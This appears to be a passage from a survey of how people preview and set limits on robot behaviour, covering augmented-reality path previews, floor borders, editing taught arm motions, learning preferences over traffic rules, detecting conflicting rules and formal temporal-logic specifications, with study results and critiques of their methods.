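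Once participants had made a plan that worked under the false assumptions, they received an explanation of the error. One group read only a text explanation. The other group read the same text and also saw a map of the vehicles and package at each step, along with a diagram of the conditions for each action, in which colours marked what was wrong or missing. Both groups answered seven questions about the explanation and then corrected their plans.

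Of 200 participants, Kumar and colleagues analysed the 169 who had managed the first plan and passed the attention checks.

| Measure | With pictures (86 people) | Text only (83 people) | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions right, out of 7 | 5.40 | 4.76 | Yes |
| Plans corrected | 69.8% | 62.7% | No |
| Average time for a successful correction | 203 seconds | 251 seconds | No |

People scored better on a test of how well they understood the explanation when it included pictures. It is unclear whether pictures also helped more people correct their plans. That difference was not significant, and the plausible range runs from a disadvantage of about 7 percentage points to an advantage of about 21. Kumar and colleagues expect a larger study to confirm the advantage. Among participants with a background in computer science, 79% corrected their plans with pictures and 59% with text, but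 those groups had only 29 and 41 members and the difference was not significant either.

Eleven participants answered at least six of the seven questions correctly but still submitted a faulty plan. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to typing errors and therefore consider the questions the better measure of understanding. But for someone who has to set a robot's limits, a typing error matters as much as a misunderstanding. Before the robot sets off, a trade-off display should therefore show the route produced by the settings the user actually entered.

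## Previewing motion and drawing limits in the robot's surroundings

A behaviour map or trade-off plot appears on a screen, so the user still has to work out how it relates to the robot's real surroundings. Augmented reality (AR) reduces this work by overlaying graphics on the user's view of those surroundings, through a headset or phone. The graphics can show where the robot is about to go, and the user can add shapes to mark areas it must not enter.

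### Judging an arm's path before it moves

Many robot arms compute a complete path before moving, so a display can show the path in advance. Rosen, Whitney and colleagues (2019), in *Communicating and controlling robot arm motion intent through mixed-reality head-mounted displays*, drew the path in a headset as a trail of blue arms that darkened from the start of the motion to the end. They had first tried an animation, but early users had to watch it several times. A single line tracing the gripper's path would have been simpler, but it would not show whether the elbow hits something.

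In a test of the display, 32 people judged whether 14 motions of an arm over a table covered in blocks would cause a collision. Participants didn't know that half of the motions would hit the blocks, and no single viewpoint showed all the blocks. Each person judged the motions in three ways: watching the real arm move and pressing a stop button if they expected a collision, studying the planned path on a monitor, and walking around the table with the headset on.

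| Measure | Stop button only | Monitor | Headset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motions judged correctly | 60% | 66% | 76% |
| Sensitivity, $d'$ | 0.79 | 0.94 | 1.79 |
| Average time per motion | Not comparable | 19.4 s | 12.0 s |
| "I could predict collisions", from 1 to 7 | 4.06 | 3.38 | 5.28 |

The sensitivity $d'$ separates the ability to recognise collisions from a general tendency to press the button:

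$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

Here $H$ is the share of colliding motions that a person calls colliding, $F$ is the share of harmless motions that they call colliding, and $z$ converts each share into standard deviations on a normal curve. $d'$ is a good measure of oversight because someone who stops every motion catches all the collisions but has a $d'$ of zero, since $H$ and $F$ are equal.

The headset was significantly better than both the monitor and the stop button, but the monitor was not significantly better than the stop button. *Communicating Robot Arm Motion Intent Through Mixed Reality Head-mounted Displays* (Rosen et al., 2017) describes the same experiment and reports a time saving of 62%, but both papers give the same average times, which work out to a saving of 38%.

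Some of the headset's advantage may come from letting people see the real blocks, whereas the monitor showed them as a cloud of points from one depth camera. Everyone used the stop button first, so they had more practice by the time they used the other two displays. The comparison between headset and monitor doesn't have this problem, because half of the participants used each one first.

Even with the headset, people misjudged about one motion in four, and they risked nothing by being wrong. The hardware made the task harder because the graphics drifted by several centimetres over a long session, appeared only in a small area, and showed virtual arms in front of real objects that should have hidden them. All 32 participants enjoyed the headset most. They rated the stop button about as usable, although they judged the motions much less accurately with it.

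In the full system, a user who dislikes a path can ask for another, and the arm moves only after the user says "move". The planner is partly random, so the next path will almost certainly be different. Rosen and colleagues did not test this part of the system. Rejecting a path gives the user control over a single run but sets no limit on later ones, so the planner may produce a similar path the next day.

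### Keeping out of a drone's way

*Mediating Human-Robot Interactions with Virtual, Augmented, and Mixed Reality* (Szafir, 2019) describes an experiment by Walker, Szafir and colleagues in which 60 people shared a room with a drone. Participants moved between workstations that the drone also used, and the drone had priority. They had eight minutes to make as many strings of beads as possible, according to *Communicating Robot Motion Intent with Augmented Reality* (Wei, 2019). Whenever the drone came to their station, they had to move at least two metres away and wait. Anyone who could tell where the drone was going next could avoid the wait by working at another station.

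Everyone wore a headset. One group saw no graphics and could only use the fact that the drone always faced its direction of travel. Each of the other four groups saw one of these displays:

| Display | What it showed | Time lost to interruptions, compared with no graphics | Rated helpfulness, up to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route points | Lines to the next destinations, with timers for arrival and departure | Significantly less | 6.96 |
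| Arrow | An arrowhead flying ahead of the drone along its path | Significantly less | 6.67 |
| Eye | A large eyeball over the drone, looking at its next destination | Significantly less | 5.83 |
| Radar | The drone's current position relative to the wearer | No significant difference | 4.21 |

The three displays that helped all gave information about the drone's future motion, while the radar showed only its current position. The route points, the arrow and the eye all saved time, but participants rated only the route points as significantly clearer than no graphics, so ratings alone would have missed part of the benefit.

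The designers had already dropped two other displays after pilot tests, as Szafir explains in an interview reposted in VRROOM's *AR Makes Robots Better Co-Workers*. One put virtual walls around the drone's future path to show people where not to walk. The walls kept appearing and disappearing as the drone moved, which cluttered the view and confused people. The other drew the path on the floor, which didn't show the drone's height. A floor path could work well for a delivery robot that stays on the ground. NYU Tandon's *Seeing Through a Robot's Eyes* describes a smartphone app that can show a mobile robot's planned route, or mark its destination with a virtual pushpin.

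The drone experiment is good evidence that previews help people foresee what a robot will do and plan around it. But participants could not stop or redirect the drone, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have noticed and prevented unwanted behaviour.

Previews also require a complete planned path, which a neural network that turns each camera image into the next short movement doesn't produce. A designer would have to predict the rest of the run with a simulator or a world model, and the preview would include any errors in that prediction. In a headset, a predicted path could look as definite as a planned one, so the display should distinguish them.

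### Drawing a border on the floor

Many people already set limits for a robot at home. A typical robot vacuum cleaner builds a map of the rooms, and its owner marks no-go zones on this map in a phone app. Other products use magnetic strips on the floor or beacons that block a straight line. Sprute, Tönnies and König (2017), in *Virtual Borders*, point out that it is hard to match a spot on the floor to a point on the map when the map has few features. They therefore let users draw on the floor itself, through a tablet with a depth camera.

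The robot's map is an occupancy grid. It divides the floor into small squares, 2.5 centimetres wide in their tests, and stores for each square the probability $M(x,y)$ that something is in the way. A border enters this map as follows:

1. The user points the tablet at the floor and selects points along the border. The tablet measures where they are, and the program converts them to map coordinates.
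2. The program joins the points with straight lines. If they don't form a closed loop, it extends both ends to the edge of the map, so a user can close off one end of a room with a single line.
3. The user selects one more point, on the side that the robot must avoid.
4. The program finds the area $A$ that is connected to this point without crossing the border, and gives every square in it a new value $\delta$:

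$$M'(x,y)=\begin{cases}\delta & \text{if } (x,y)\in A\\ M(x,y) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If $\delta$ is 1, the robot plans its route as if the whole area were a solid obstacle. This works with any route planner that uses the map. In a demonstration, the robot was about to drive straight across a carpet, but after the change it planned a route around it. If the user chooses a lower value, the robot might still cross the area when the way around is long enough, depending on the planner. The border would then discourage crossing rather than prevent it.

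The tablet shows the border and the occupied squares of the robot's map over the camera image, so the user can see and correct mistakes. An alternative in *This Far, No Further* (Sprute, Tönnies and König, 2017) needs only a laser pointer. The robot follows the red spot across the floor, and its path becomes the border. The user can watch the border take shape, but once it is finished, nothing shows where it runs.

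### How accurate the borders were

Fifteen people without robotics experience used both methods to keep a robot off a carpet measuring 2 metres by 1.25. Sprute and colleagues compared the area each person marked, $U$, with the true area of the carpet, $G$, by dividing the overlap by the total area that the two cover together:

$$J=\frac{|G\cap U|}{|G\cup U|}$$

They also had one person mark ten areas of different shapes, five times each.

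| Method | 15 first-time users: accuracy | 15 first-time users: time | One practised user: accuracy | One practised user: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tablet | 68.5% | 40 s | 85.3% | 27 s |
| Laser pointer | 66.4% | 112 s | 84.6% | 79 s |

The methods were about equally accurate, but the tablet was nearly three times as fast because the user didn't have to wait for the robot to drive along the border. Sprute and colleagues attribute the single user's better results to practice, though this person also marked different shapes.

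For this carpet, an accuracy of 68.5% corresponds to a border about 16 centimetres too far out on every side, or about 13 centimetres too far in. Both errors get the same score, but the first leaves a strip of floor uncleaned, while the second lets the robot drive onto the carpet. A test of limits should therefore count these errors separately, and users should draw their borders with a margin. But in a corridor where five centimetres can determine whether the robot gets past a gurney, a margin of 16 centimetres might block it.

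Some of the error came from aligning the tablet with the robot's map by hand. In the single user's tests, this slightly rotated all the tablet borders. Users could easily miss such an error because the tablet uses the same alignment to store and display the border. The line would appear exactly where they drew it, while the robot avoided a slightly different area. Users could notice the error if the walls in the robot's map didn't line up with the real walls on the screen.

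### Editing a learned motion with ARC-LfD

A robot arm needs limits on height and angle as well as on position. Luebbers, Brooks and colleagues, in *ARC-LfD*, present a headset program for setting such limits on motions that a person has taught the arm. The name stands for augmented reality for constrained learning from demonstration. A user works with it in a loop:

1. The user takes hold of the arm and guides it through the task several times. The program lines up the recordings so that the same stage of the task matches in all of them, even if one was slower.
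2. It divides the recordings into groups of neighbouring points called keyframes. For each keyframe, it fits a probability distribution that describes where the gripper was and how it was turned.
3. The headset shows one virtual gripper, or hologram, per keyframe in the real workspace. Their colours run from green to grey in the order of the motion.
4. The user creates a limit and adjusts it by hand. A height limit appears as a plane with arrows on the permitted side, an orientation limit as a cone and fan around the gripper, and a position limit as a cylinder over the target.
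5. The user chooses the keyframes to which the limit applies. Any hologram that violates it turns bright red.
6. The program fits the distributions of these keyframes again so that they respect the limit, and the headset shows the new motion.
7. The user repeats steps 4 to 6 until satisfied, and then lets the robot carry out the motion.

The program refits the distributions by rejection sampling. It draws random gripper positions from the old distribution, throws away those that break the limit and fits a new distribution to the rest. Suppose the gripper's height at one keyframe follows a bell curve with a mean of 20 centimetres and a standard deviation of 5, and the user requires at least 25. About 16% of the samples pass, and a bell curve fitted to those has a mean of 27.6 centimetres and a standard deviation of 2.2.

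About 12% of this new curve still lies below 25 centimetres, because a bell curve has no sharp edge. The program therefore has to check the limit again when the robot moves, and use only positions that meet it. The demonstrations also need to vary. If the user had asked for at least 40 centimetres, only about three samples in 100,000 would have passed, leaving the program almost nothing to fit.

Luebbers and colleagues tested ARC-LfD in three case studies, with a member of their team as the user and eight demonstrations for each task. In one, the arm had to put a block into a tight crate that stood either upright or on its side. An orientation limit on the last keyframes made the arm turn the block the right way. In another, a height limit kept the arm above new foam obstacles. In the third, a position limit moved the start of a pouring motion to a bowl's new location. Checking and editing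 a motion took about 120 seconds on average, and none of the changes required new demonstrations.

These case studies show that the program works for someone who knows it well, but not whether a shop-floor worker would choose the right limit, apply it to the right keyframes or notice a missing limit. Luebbers and colleagues cite the arm and drone experiments to support their design, but participants in those experiments watched previews and did not set limits.

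Each hologram in the preview is a single random sample from its keyframe's distribution. The robot draws new samples when it moves, so it may not follow the path that the user approved. Suppose one in six of its possible motions would brush against a lamp for which the user has set no limit. One preview would have only a 17% chance of showing this, and ten independent previews would have an 84% chance of showing it at least once. The headset could show several samples at once or, better, search for the sample that comes closest to any object and show that one too.

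The holograms also leave out all of the arm except the gripper, and the elbow may hit something even if the gripper stays within every limit. The program checks the limits at positions drawn from the keyframes and then plans a path from each position to the next, so a user who sees only the keyframes could miss a dip in the path between them.

*Learning robot motor skills with mixed reality* (Rosen, Rammohan and Jha, 2022) proposes a program that would let users place virtual spheres and boxes that the gripper must not enter. The program would compute the gripper's distance from the surface of each shape, counting it as negative inside, and adjust the learned motion so that this distance never falls below zero. If it finds such a motion, that motion is guaranteed to keep the gripper outside the shapes. The researchers had not yet built the interface or tested it with users.

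### Safety planes and where a limit takes effect

Industrial arms already have a limit that resembles the height plane in ARC-LfD. On Universal Robots arms, for example, an engineer can define safety planes, which are flat boundaries that the tool must not cross. A plane can instead make the arm slow down once the tool has passed it. The engineer sets the planes on the arm's control tablet, which shows them next to a model of the robot rather than in the room itself.

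The main difference is that ARC-LfD changes the motion the robot has learned, while a safety plane leaves the program unchanged and relies on a separate safety system to check the arm as it moves. If someone later teaches the arm a new task, the safety plane still applies, but an ARC-LfD limit covers only one motion.

| Limit | What the user sets | Where it takes effect | How the robot could still break it |
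|---|---|---|---|
| No-go zone in an app | A shape on the robot's map | Route planning | The user marks the wrong place, or the robot misjudges its position |
| Virtual border | Points on the real floor | Route planning | The tablet and map don't line up, or the robot misjudges its position |
| ARC-LfD limit | A plane, cone or cylinder at chosen keyframes | The learned motion | The gripper breaks it between keyframes |
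| Safety plane | A plane in the arm's workspace | A check while the arm moves | A part of the arm that the check does not cover crosses it |

A display that draws all of these as the same kind of translucent wall would hide important differences. A nurse who sees a wall across a doorway may assume that the robot cannot pass it, but if the wall marks a virtual border, the robot could drive through it after losing track of its position.

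### Who benefits from AR

AR might be most helpful to people who find it hard to picture a movement in their heads. Leins, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Robot Programming with Augmented Reality*, studied this with 71 people who learned to program a robot arm to pick up a workpiece and put it down elsewhere. One group used the arm's normal control tablet and a PDF manual. The other group wore a headset with the same controls and instructions. The headset also showed arrows around the moving joint, the directions in which the gripper could move, and the programmed points and path in the real workspace.

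Leins and colleagues predicted that the headset group would rate its system as more usable and the effort caused by the interface and instructions as lower, but neither difference was significant. The control tablet already scored 79 out of 100 for usability, which left little room for improvement. The headset group did finish faster, averaging 23.1 minutes against 26.7. The paper does not test this difference, but given the spread of the times, it is unlikely to be due to chance.

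Participants also took a test of recognising rotated objects, scored from 0 to 20. In the control tablet group, each additional point was associated with a usability rating 1.5 points higher, and people with higher scores reported less unnecessary effort. Neither relationship was significant in the headset group. Leins and colleagues interpret this as a sign that AR compensates for weaker spatial ability.

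This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. In the headset group, each extra point on the test still went with a usability rating 0.9 points higher, and the difference between 0.9 and 1.5 is smaller than its standard error. Leins and colleagues call the analysis exploratory and say they had too few participants to test the difference directly. All participants kept working until their program ran correctly, so the study doesn't show whether AR helped anyone avoid mistakes. The collision experiment measured how often people were right, so repeating it with a test of spatial ability would be useful.

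For now, a hospital has no good reason to assume that everyone who oversees its robots needs a headset. A headset may be more useful to people who struggle to read a robot's path on a screen, and an engineer who can already do this may gain little from it.

### One layout at a time

The main weakness of AR is that it shows the robot only in its current surroundings. A manager who previews a delivery in an empty corridor does not learn what the robot will do when two gurneys are there. Previewing in the real corridor may make this problem worse than a clip on a screen would, because the preview looks specific and complete.

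Drawn limits suffer less from this weakness than previews do. Someone who bans the robot from the shower room doesn't need to foresee what it would do there, and the ban holds however the gurneys are arranged, though the robot's detours may change with the layout. Drawn limits become a problem when the objects or people they concern can move. A border around a carpet protects the wrong piece of floor after someone moves the carpet. The height limit in the foam experiment works only until someone stacks the foam higher. No fixed shape on the floor can express a minimum distance of 0.8 metres from anyone walking.

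Luebbers and colleagues answer that users can edit the limits whenever the surroundings change. An edit takes two minutes, which is quick enough for a workshop that changes its setup once a week, but somebody has to notice the change before the robot moves. Users could not keep up in a hospital corridor that changes every few minutes.

In such places, it is better to attach the limit to the object than to the floor. A cylinder could follow a gurney or a person as they move, as long as the robot recognises and tracks them reliably. *Learning Virtual Borders through Semantic Scene Understanding and Augmented Reality* moves towards this by proposing a program that recognises what is in a scene, learns from the borders users have drawn and helps them draw new ones. If it learned that a user always excludes carpets, for example, it could suggest a border around a new one. The user would have to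 check whether the program had inferred the right reason for the earlier borders, since someone who excluded three carpets may have done so only because of their long fringes.

Designers could also show other layouts in the headset. A simulator can place virtual gurneys and visitors in the real corridor, and the headset can show how the robot would move among them. RoCUS could supply the situations, such as likely ones where the robot passes very close to people, and a behaviour map could supply pairs of layouts on either side of a sudden change in behaviour. The manager would see a limit together with several runs that test it, and could move the limit and watch the runs change. After the robot adapts, the headset could also show its old and new paths together.

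None of the experiments in this section tried this, and it would be hard to do well. Dozens of paths on one floor would probably clutter the view as much as the virtual walls did in the drone pilot. Showing the layouts one after another would avoid the clutter, but the manager would again be watching a few selected runs and would need to know how often each kind of situation occurs. Colour on the floor could show how often the robot enters each spot across many runs, but not which layouts lead it there.

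## Showing what a limit costs and where limits conflict

Someone who draws a border on the floor can see where the robot may not go, but not the detours the border causes or the deliveries it makes impossible. These effects depend on all the robot's trips and other limits, so a first set of limits is often poor even when each one is sensible.

In *Assessing user specifications for robot task planning*, Blidaru, Smith and Kulić (2018) asked eight students to draw no-go zones and roads on the map of a simulated warehouse. A robot had to get from any of three starting points to any of three destinations. The students each drew 23 zones and roads on average, which covered just over half of the map. One student cut off a destination from one of the starting points without noticing. The other seven students' limits made the robot's trips 17% longer on average.

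The students couldn't tell how well they had done. The three whose limits caused the smallest detours rated their own work at 7.3 out of 10 on average, while those with the largest detours gave themselves 8.8. Eight people are too few to show that worse designers are more confident, but the student whose limits made a destination unreachable also gave a high rating. Some students also planned only for the nine trips in the task. At least one set of limits blocked all traffic between the lower and upper parts of the map, which would matter once the robot was given new trips.

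### Learning what each rule is worth

Wilde, Blidaru and colleagues (2020), in *Improving user specifications for robot behavior through active preference learning*, built a program that helps users revise their limits. The user sets traffic rules by drawing roads, areas to avoid and speed-limit zones on a factory map. At first, the robot follows all of these rules. The program then searches for a quicker path that breaks a rule and shows it next to the current path, and the user chooses between them. In active preference learning, a program selects which choices like this to offer and infers what the user wants from the answers.

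The program assumes that the user judges a path $P$ by its cost in seconds:

$$C(P) = t(P) + \sum_k \phi_k(P)\,w_k$$

Here $t(P)$ is the travel time, and $\phi_k(P)$ counts the steps on the map where the path breaks rule $k$. The weight $w_k$ is the number of seconds the user would give up to avoid one such step. Roads also carry a negative weight that rewards the robot for following them. The user never enters the weights, and the program has to infer them. If the user prefers path $A$ to path $B$, then $A$ must have the lower cost, so

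$$\sum_k \big(\phi_k(A)-\phi_k(B)\big)\,w_k \le t(B)-t(A)$$

The program discards all weights that violate this inequality.

Suppose a hospital manager has told the robot to avoid a waiting area, and the program prompts for input on two trips. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Trip | Path around the area | Path through the area | Manager's choice | What follows for $w$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
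| To the laboratory | 200 s | 140 s, 10 steps inside | Through | $10w \le 60$, so $w \le 6$ |
| To the pharmacy | 90 s | 70 s, 5 steps inside | Around | $5w \ge 20$, so $w \ge 4$ |

Avoiding a step inside the waiting area is therefore worth between 4 and 6 seconds to this manager. On another trip with ten steps inside, the robot should go around if the shortcut saves 30 seconds and go through if it saves 80. The program needs to ask again only if the saving is between 40 and 60 seconds. Wilde and colleagues call weights equivalent if they lead to the same path, and the program stops asking once all the remaining weights are equivalent. If it runs out of questions earlier, it uses the highest weights that fit the answers, here 6 seconds per step.

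This method turns every limit into a weight, so enough saved time can outweigh any of them. Wilde and colleagues intend it for rules that are not mandatory. A hospital would have to keep its strict limits out of the program, or the robot might propose breaking them to save a few minutes.

### Who accepted the shortcuts

Wilde and colleagues tested the program with 31 people, 24 of them from an engineering faculty. Ten had used the system once before. Participants drew between 10 and 38 traffic rules, then made up to 20 choices between two paths. The screen showed both paths on the map with their travel times and a list of the rules each would break. When a participant selected a path, the map highlighted where that path broke a rule.

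All but one participant accepted at least one path that differed from what their rules required. They chose the alternative in 44% of comparisons, and at least once for 62% of the trips they were asked about.

| Average over participants, relative to a robot without traffic rules | First rules | Revised rules |
|---|---|---|
| Travel time | 1.81 | 1.55 |
| Entropy of the robot's possible movements | 0.881 | 0.914 |

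Travel time fell by 14%. People whose first rules had slowed the robot most gained the most, and the standard deviation between participants fell from 0.43 to 0.22. First-time users gained more than those who had used the system before. These results are good evidence that people draw rules without foreseeing the detours, and that they will give up some of those rules once they see a specific alternative.

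The entropy figure measures how many options the rules leave the robot at each point on the map. It rose, so the revised robot was harder to predict. Workers may no longer be able to count on the robot staying on its road, and nothing on the screen showed this drawback.

The time saving is also partly built into the method. The program starts from the strictest reading of the rules and can only relax it. From a small random sample of trips, it picks the one on which the alternative saves the most time. An answer about one trip can change the robot's path on a trip the user has never seen, and the researchers didn't ask participants whether they approved of those paths. The study had no comparison group that revised its own rules with the travel times on screen. This simpler display might have worked too, since almost half of the participants wanted to change their rules during the questions.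 Participants rated their specifications between 7.5 and 7.9 out of 10 on average at every stage, although trips were much slower under the first rules than under the revised ones.

### Answers that contradict each other

A choice between two paths conveys little about the user's reasons. Some participants rejected a path that broke both an important rule and a minor one, although they would have accepted a path that broke only the minor one. The program couldn't determine which rule had caused the rejection. Others were frustrated when both paths were bad. According to the University of Waterloo, the researchers have since extended the work to let users correct the robot's path directly.

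Four of the 31 participants gave answers that no set of weights could explain. In the waiting-area example, this would happen if the manager later refused a shortcut that saved 70 seconds for ten steps inside, because refusing it requires $w \ge 7$. The manager might have a good reason, such as visiting hours, that the cost formula doesn't include.

Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2019), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Collaborative Task Specification Using Equivalence Regions*, therefore treat an answer as evidence rather than proof. Suppose a user's answers match their real weights with probability $p$. If the program starts with even odds and the user prefers path $A$ in $k$ out of $n$ comparisons with the same path $B$, the probability that $A$ really has the lower cost is

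$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{n-2k}}$$

With $p = 0.9$, one answer in favour of $A$ puts its probability at 90%, and a second raises it to 98.8%. If the third answer favours $B$, the probability of $A$ drops back to 90% and the program can continue, but it needs more questions. In simulations with up to 30 questions, the program found the right weights in about 80% of trials when 90% of the answers were accurate, but in only 42% of trials when 80% of the answers were accurate. Real users had drawn the traffic rules for these simulations, but the researchers simulated the answers.

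### Taught behaviours that block each other

Limits and instructions can also interfere with each other. Suppose hospital staff have taught their robot these two rules:

| Rule | Conditions | Action | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Battery low | Go and recharge | 30 |
| B | Battery low and specimen on board | Finish the delivery first | 10 |

Rule B will never run. Whenever its conditions hold, those of rule A hold as well, and the robot follows the rule with the higher priority. Koay, Webster and colleagues (2021), in *Use and usability of software verification methods to detect behaviour interference*, describe a program that finds such cases by static checking, which means that it compares the rules without running the robot. If $P(b)$ is the set of conditions for behaviour $b$, then $b_1$ overrides $b_2$ when

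$$P(b_1)\subseteq P(b_2)\quad\text{and } b_1 \text{ has the higher priority}$$

If the priorities are equal, $b_1$ interferes with $b_2$, and the user can't be sure which one the robot will follow. The program also reports a "potential" override when the behaviour with more conditions has the higher priority, although users often want that order. For example, if rule B had priority 40, the robot would correctly finish urgent deliveries and recharge at other times, but the program would still report a potential override.

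The check takes less than a second, so a user can get a warning while teaching the robot. It misses conflicts between rules whose conditions only partly overlap. For example, one rule might apply when the battery is low during visiting hours, and another when the battery is low and a specimen is on board. Both apply when all three conditions hold, but neither rule's conditions include all of the other's. The program also doesn't detect overlap between times described differently, such as "morning" and "between ten and eleven." Model checking, which explores the states the system can reach, could find more problems, but Koay and colleagues chose the simpler method because its results are easier to explain.

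The screen for teaching a care robot in a house full of sensors includes a program that checks whether a new behaviour conflicts with an old one. When the program finds a conflict, the screen shows both behaviours and the conditions they share, and the user can change the behaviours, delete one or ignore the warning. The screen shows only one conflict at a time to avoid overloading the user.

Twenty people aged 26 to 69 played technicians setting up the robot for a fictional older woman called Ethel. Their instructions contained two conflicts. In one, the robot had to go to the kitchen when the kettle was on, but also ask Ethel whether she was making tea and go to the sofa. Each participant got a warning about one conflict. They discovered the other only when they tested the robot and it didn't do what they had taught it.

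Participants rated the system 4.0 out of 5 for helping them resolve inconsistencies when it gave warnings, and 3.3 when it didn't. They rated it 4.45 with warnings and 3.8 without for helping them understand how behaviours interfere. Both differences were significant, but general usability ratings hardly differed. Koay and colleagues did not report how many conflicts participants resolved correctly, so it's unclear whether the warnings improved the robots' behaviour. They found no effect of programming experience, but they could easily have missed one with only eight experienced participants.

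The test may also understate the value of a warning. Participants tried out each behaviour right after teaching it, but in a real home a conflict might not appear until weeks later, when the right conditions coincide.

### Limits that no plan can satisfy

Sometimes a set of limits makes the robot's job impossible. Software can detect this, but a message that no plan exists doesn't help a user who has entered twenty limits find the cause. Raman and Kress-Gazit (2014), in *Unsynthesizable Cores*, therefore developed methods for extracting a minimal part of the specification that explains the failure.

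The same idea exists for planning programs. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) defines a minimal unsolvable subset as a set of requirements that no plan can meet together, though a plan can meet the rest if the user drops any one. A minimal correction set is a set of requirements that the user can drop to make all the others achievable together, with none dropped unnecessarily.

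Suppose a hospital has four requirements for its robot:

1. Deliver within ten minutes.
2. Drive at most 0.5 metres a second beside beds.
3. Stay out of the outpatient corridor.
4. Stay out of the visitors' lift.

Suppose requirements 1, 2 and 3 conflict, and so do 1 and 4. A correction has to drop at least one requirement from every conflict, so the user has three minimal corrections: drop 1, drop 2 and 4, or drop 3 and 4. A list of conflicts shows what is wrong, but if requirement 1 is a deadline, the list of corrections makes it much easier to see that relaxing the deadline would be enough.

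These lists can become long. In Fouilhé and colleagues' experiment, a task with 19 goals had 224 minimal conflicts and 313 minimal corrections. A program could show only the smallest correction, but finding it can be slow. *On the Minimal Revision Problem of Specification Automata* (Kim, Fainekos and Sankaranarayanan, 2014) proves that a version of this problem for robot tasks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every large case. The paper's approximate method found the smallest revision in most tests. The smallest revision may still be the wrong one, since a hospital might rather give up two minor preferences than the speed limit beside beds.

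*RADAR-X* (2020) describes a planning interface that shows users which of their requested actions conflict and prompts them to choose which to drop. A scheduling tool in *Trustworthy and Explainable Decision-Making for Workforce allocation* (2024) lists the conflicting constraints and draws a timetable with as many tasks as possible. Tasks that don't fit appear on a separate line labelled "Unset". A similar display could show the deliveries a robot can still make and list the others beside the limits that block them.

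Even experts can set requirements that are impossible to meet. *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* (Eifler and Hoffmann, 2020) describes a pilot study in which six planning researchers chose goals for two delivery trucks with limited fuel. Almost all started with a combination that no plan could satisfy. The tool could answer questions only about an existing plan, and most participants complained that they couldn't ask why no plan existed.

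*Evaluating Plan-Property Dependencies* (Eifler, Brandao and colleagues, 2022) tested the explanations on a larger scale, with 100 people for each of three tasks: family errands, parcel deliveries and a Mars rover's data collection. Participants earned a bonus for satisfying the most valuable combination of goals. Half of them could ask why a plan left out a goal, and the program listed the other goals they would have to give up to include it.

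The explanations led to significantly better plans for the family errands, and for the deliveries in the second half of the session. They made no significant difference for the rover, which had 102 minimal conflicts. Participants rated the explanations at about 6 out of 7 for helpfulness in all three tasks, so the ratings did not show where the explanations did not help. The researchers also excluded people who could have asked questions but never did, which may have made the explanations look more useful than they would be to everyone who has access to them.

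Fouilhé and colleagues then compared fixed questions and answers with a chat program based on a large language model. The 66 people with the chat program scored an average of 20.8 out of 27, and the 65 with fixed answers scored 20.5, which is not a significant difference. But the chat group rated the explanations as significantly more helpful. A hospital that chose between the two based on staff ratings would probably buy the chat program without getting better plans.

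### Does showing the cost weaken safety?

A display that shows how much time a limit adds may tempt people to relax it. In Wilde and colleagues' study, 30 of 31 people gave up part of their own rules, which is consistent with this worry. The screen showed how many seconds breaking a rule would save, but it showed the harm only as a highlighted area, with no figure for how close the robot would come to people.

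Experience with factory machines shows that people bypass safeguards that slow them down. According to DGUV, the umbrella organisation of Germany's statutory accident insurers, around 1,000 safety experts estimated in 2006 that people had tampered with the safeguards on at least 37% of stationary industrial machines, permanently or temporarily. One reason was to speed up work. In a later publication about a 2020 to 2022 survey, DGUV notes that safety experts still report the problem across all industries.

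However, these workers noticed the delay every day without a display. If a display hides the delay from the manager who sets the limit, someone on the ward may later switch the limit off. A manager who sees the delay in advance still has time to find a limit that staff will keep.

There is also some evidence that people consider risk as well as speed when choosing a path. In *Robot Navigation in Risky, Crowded Environments* (2023), 82 people chose between paths through a grocery store that differed in travel time and in the risk of being coughed at by someone infectious. They generally gave risk more weight than time. Their choices did not match how they described their own attitudes to risk and urgency, so asking managers how cautious they are can't replace showing them paths. However, the study used imagined risks to a shopper, whereas a manager who relaxes a robot's limits mostly puts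 other people at risk.

An accurate figure for lost time could even make some speed limits seem less of a delay. Peer and Gamliel (2013) explain in *Pace yourself* that people overestimate the time they save by speeding up when they are already going fast, and underestimate it when they are going slowly. Over 60 metres, a robot that speeds up from 0.9 to 1.1 metres a second saves 12 seconds, while one that speeds up from 0.3 to 0.5 saves 80. *Speeding and the time-saving bias* (2010) suggests that this error may help explain why some drivers break speed limits. According to Stockholm University's *Mental models of driving and speed*, a speedometer that shows minutes per kilometre removed or weakened the error. A similar display might stop a manager from raising a speed limit that is already high, but it would also show that a very low limit beside beds adds more time than the manager had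 thought.

None of these studies compared people who saw how much a safety limit reduces a robot's performance with people who didn't, so the objection remains untested. In the meantime, a designer can lock the limits that protect people and still show how much they reduce performance. A manager who sees that the speed limit beside beds adds 80 seconds to each delivery could send the robot earlier or choose another route, but couldn't raise its speed.

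## Written rules and how well people can check them

A written rule can cover every situation at once, including ones that nobody has previewed or simulated, whereas a border on the floor protects one place and a height limit on a taught motion applies only to that motion. For example, "Stay at least 0.8 metres from anyone" applies in an empty corridor, in a crowded one and on a wet floor. Engineers write such rules in temporal logic, a family of formal languages for conditions that must hold over time. Software can then use the rules to plan a route, check a recorded run or monitor the robot while it works. But a person still has to decide whether a rule is the right one, and in experiments people have done this badly.

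### Always, eventually and until

Temporal logic adds a few operators to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not". "Always", written $G$ for "globally", requires a condition to hold at every moment. "Eventually", written $F$ for "finally", requires it to hold at least once. "Until", written $U$, joins two conditions: $x\,U\,y$ requires $y$ to happen at some point and $x$ to hold at every moment before that. With these operators an engineer can limit the order of actions. For example, this rule forbids the hospital robot to take a new load after a specimen until someone has cleaned it:

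$$G\big(\text{specimen delivered} \rightarrow (\text{no new load}\ U\ \text{cleaned})\big)$$

Linear temporal logic (LTL) deals with conditions that are either true or false at each step, such as whether the drawer is open. Signal temporal logic (STL) adds time limits and measured quantities, such as distance and speed. Suppose the robot has to reach the lift within five seconds and stay at least 0.8 metres from everyone on the way. If $d$ is its distance to the nearest person and $g$ its distance to the lift door, both in metres, the rule is

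$$G_{[0,5]}(d \ge 0.8)\ \wedge\ F_{[0,5]}(g \le 0.5)$$

where $\wedge$ means "and", and being within half a metre of the door counts as reaching it.

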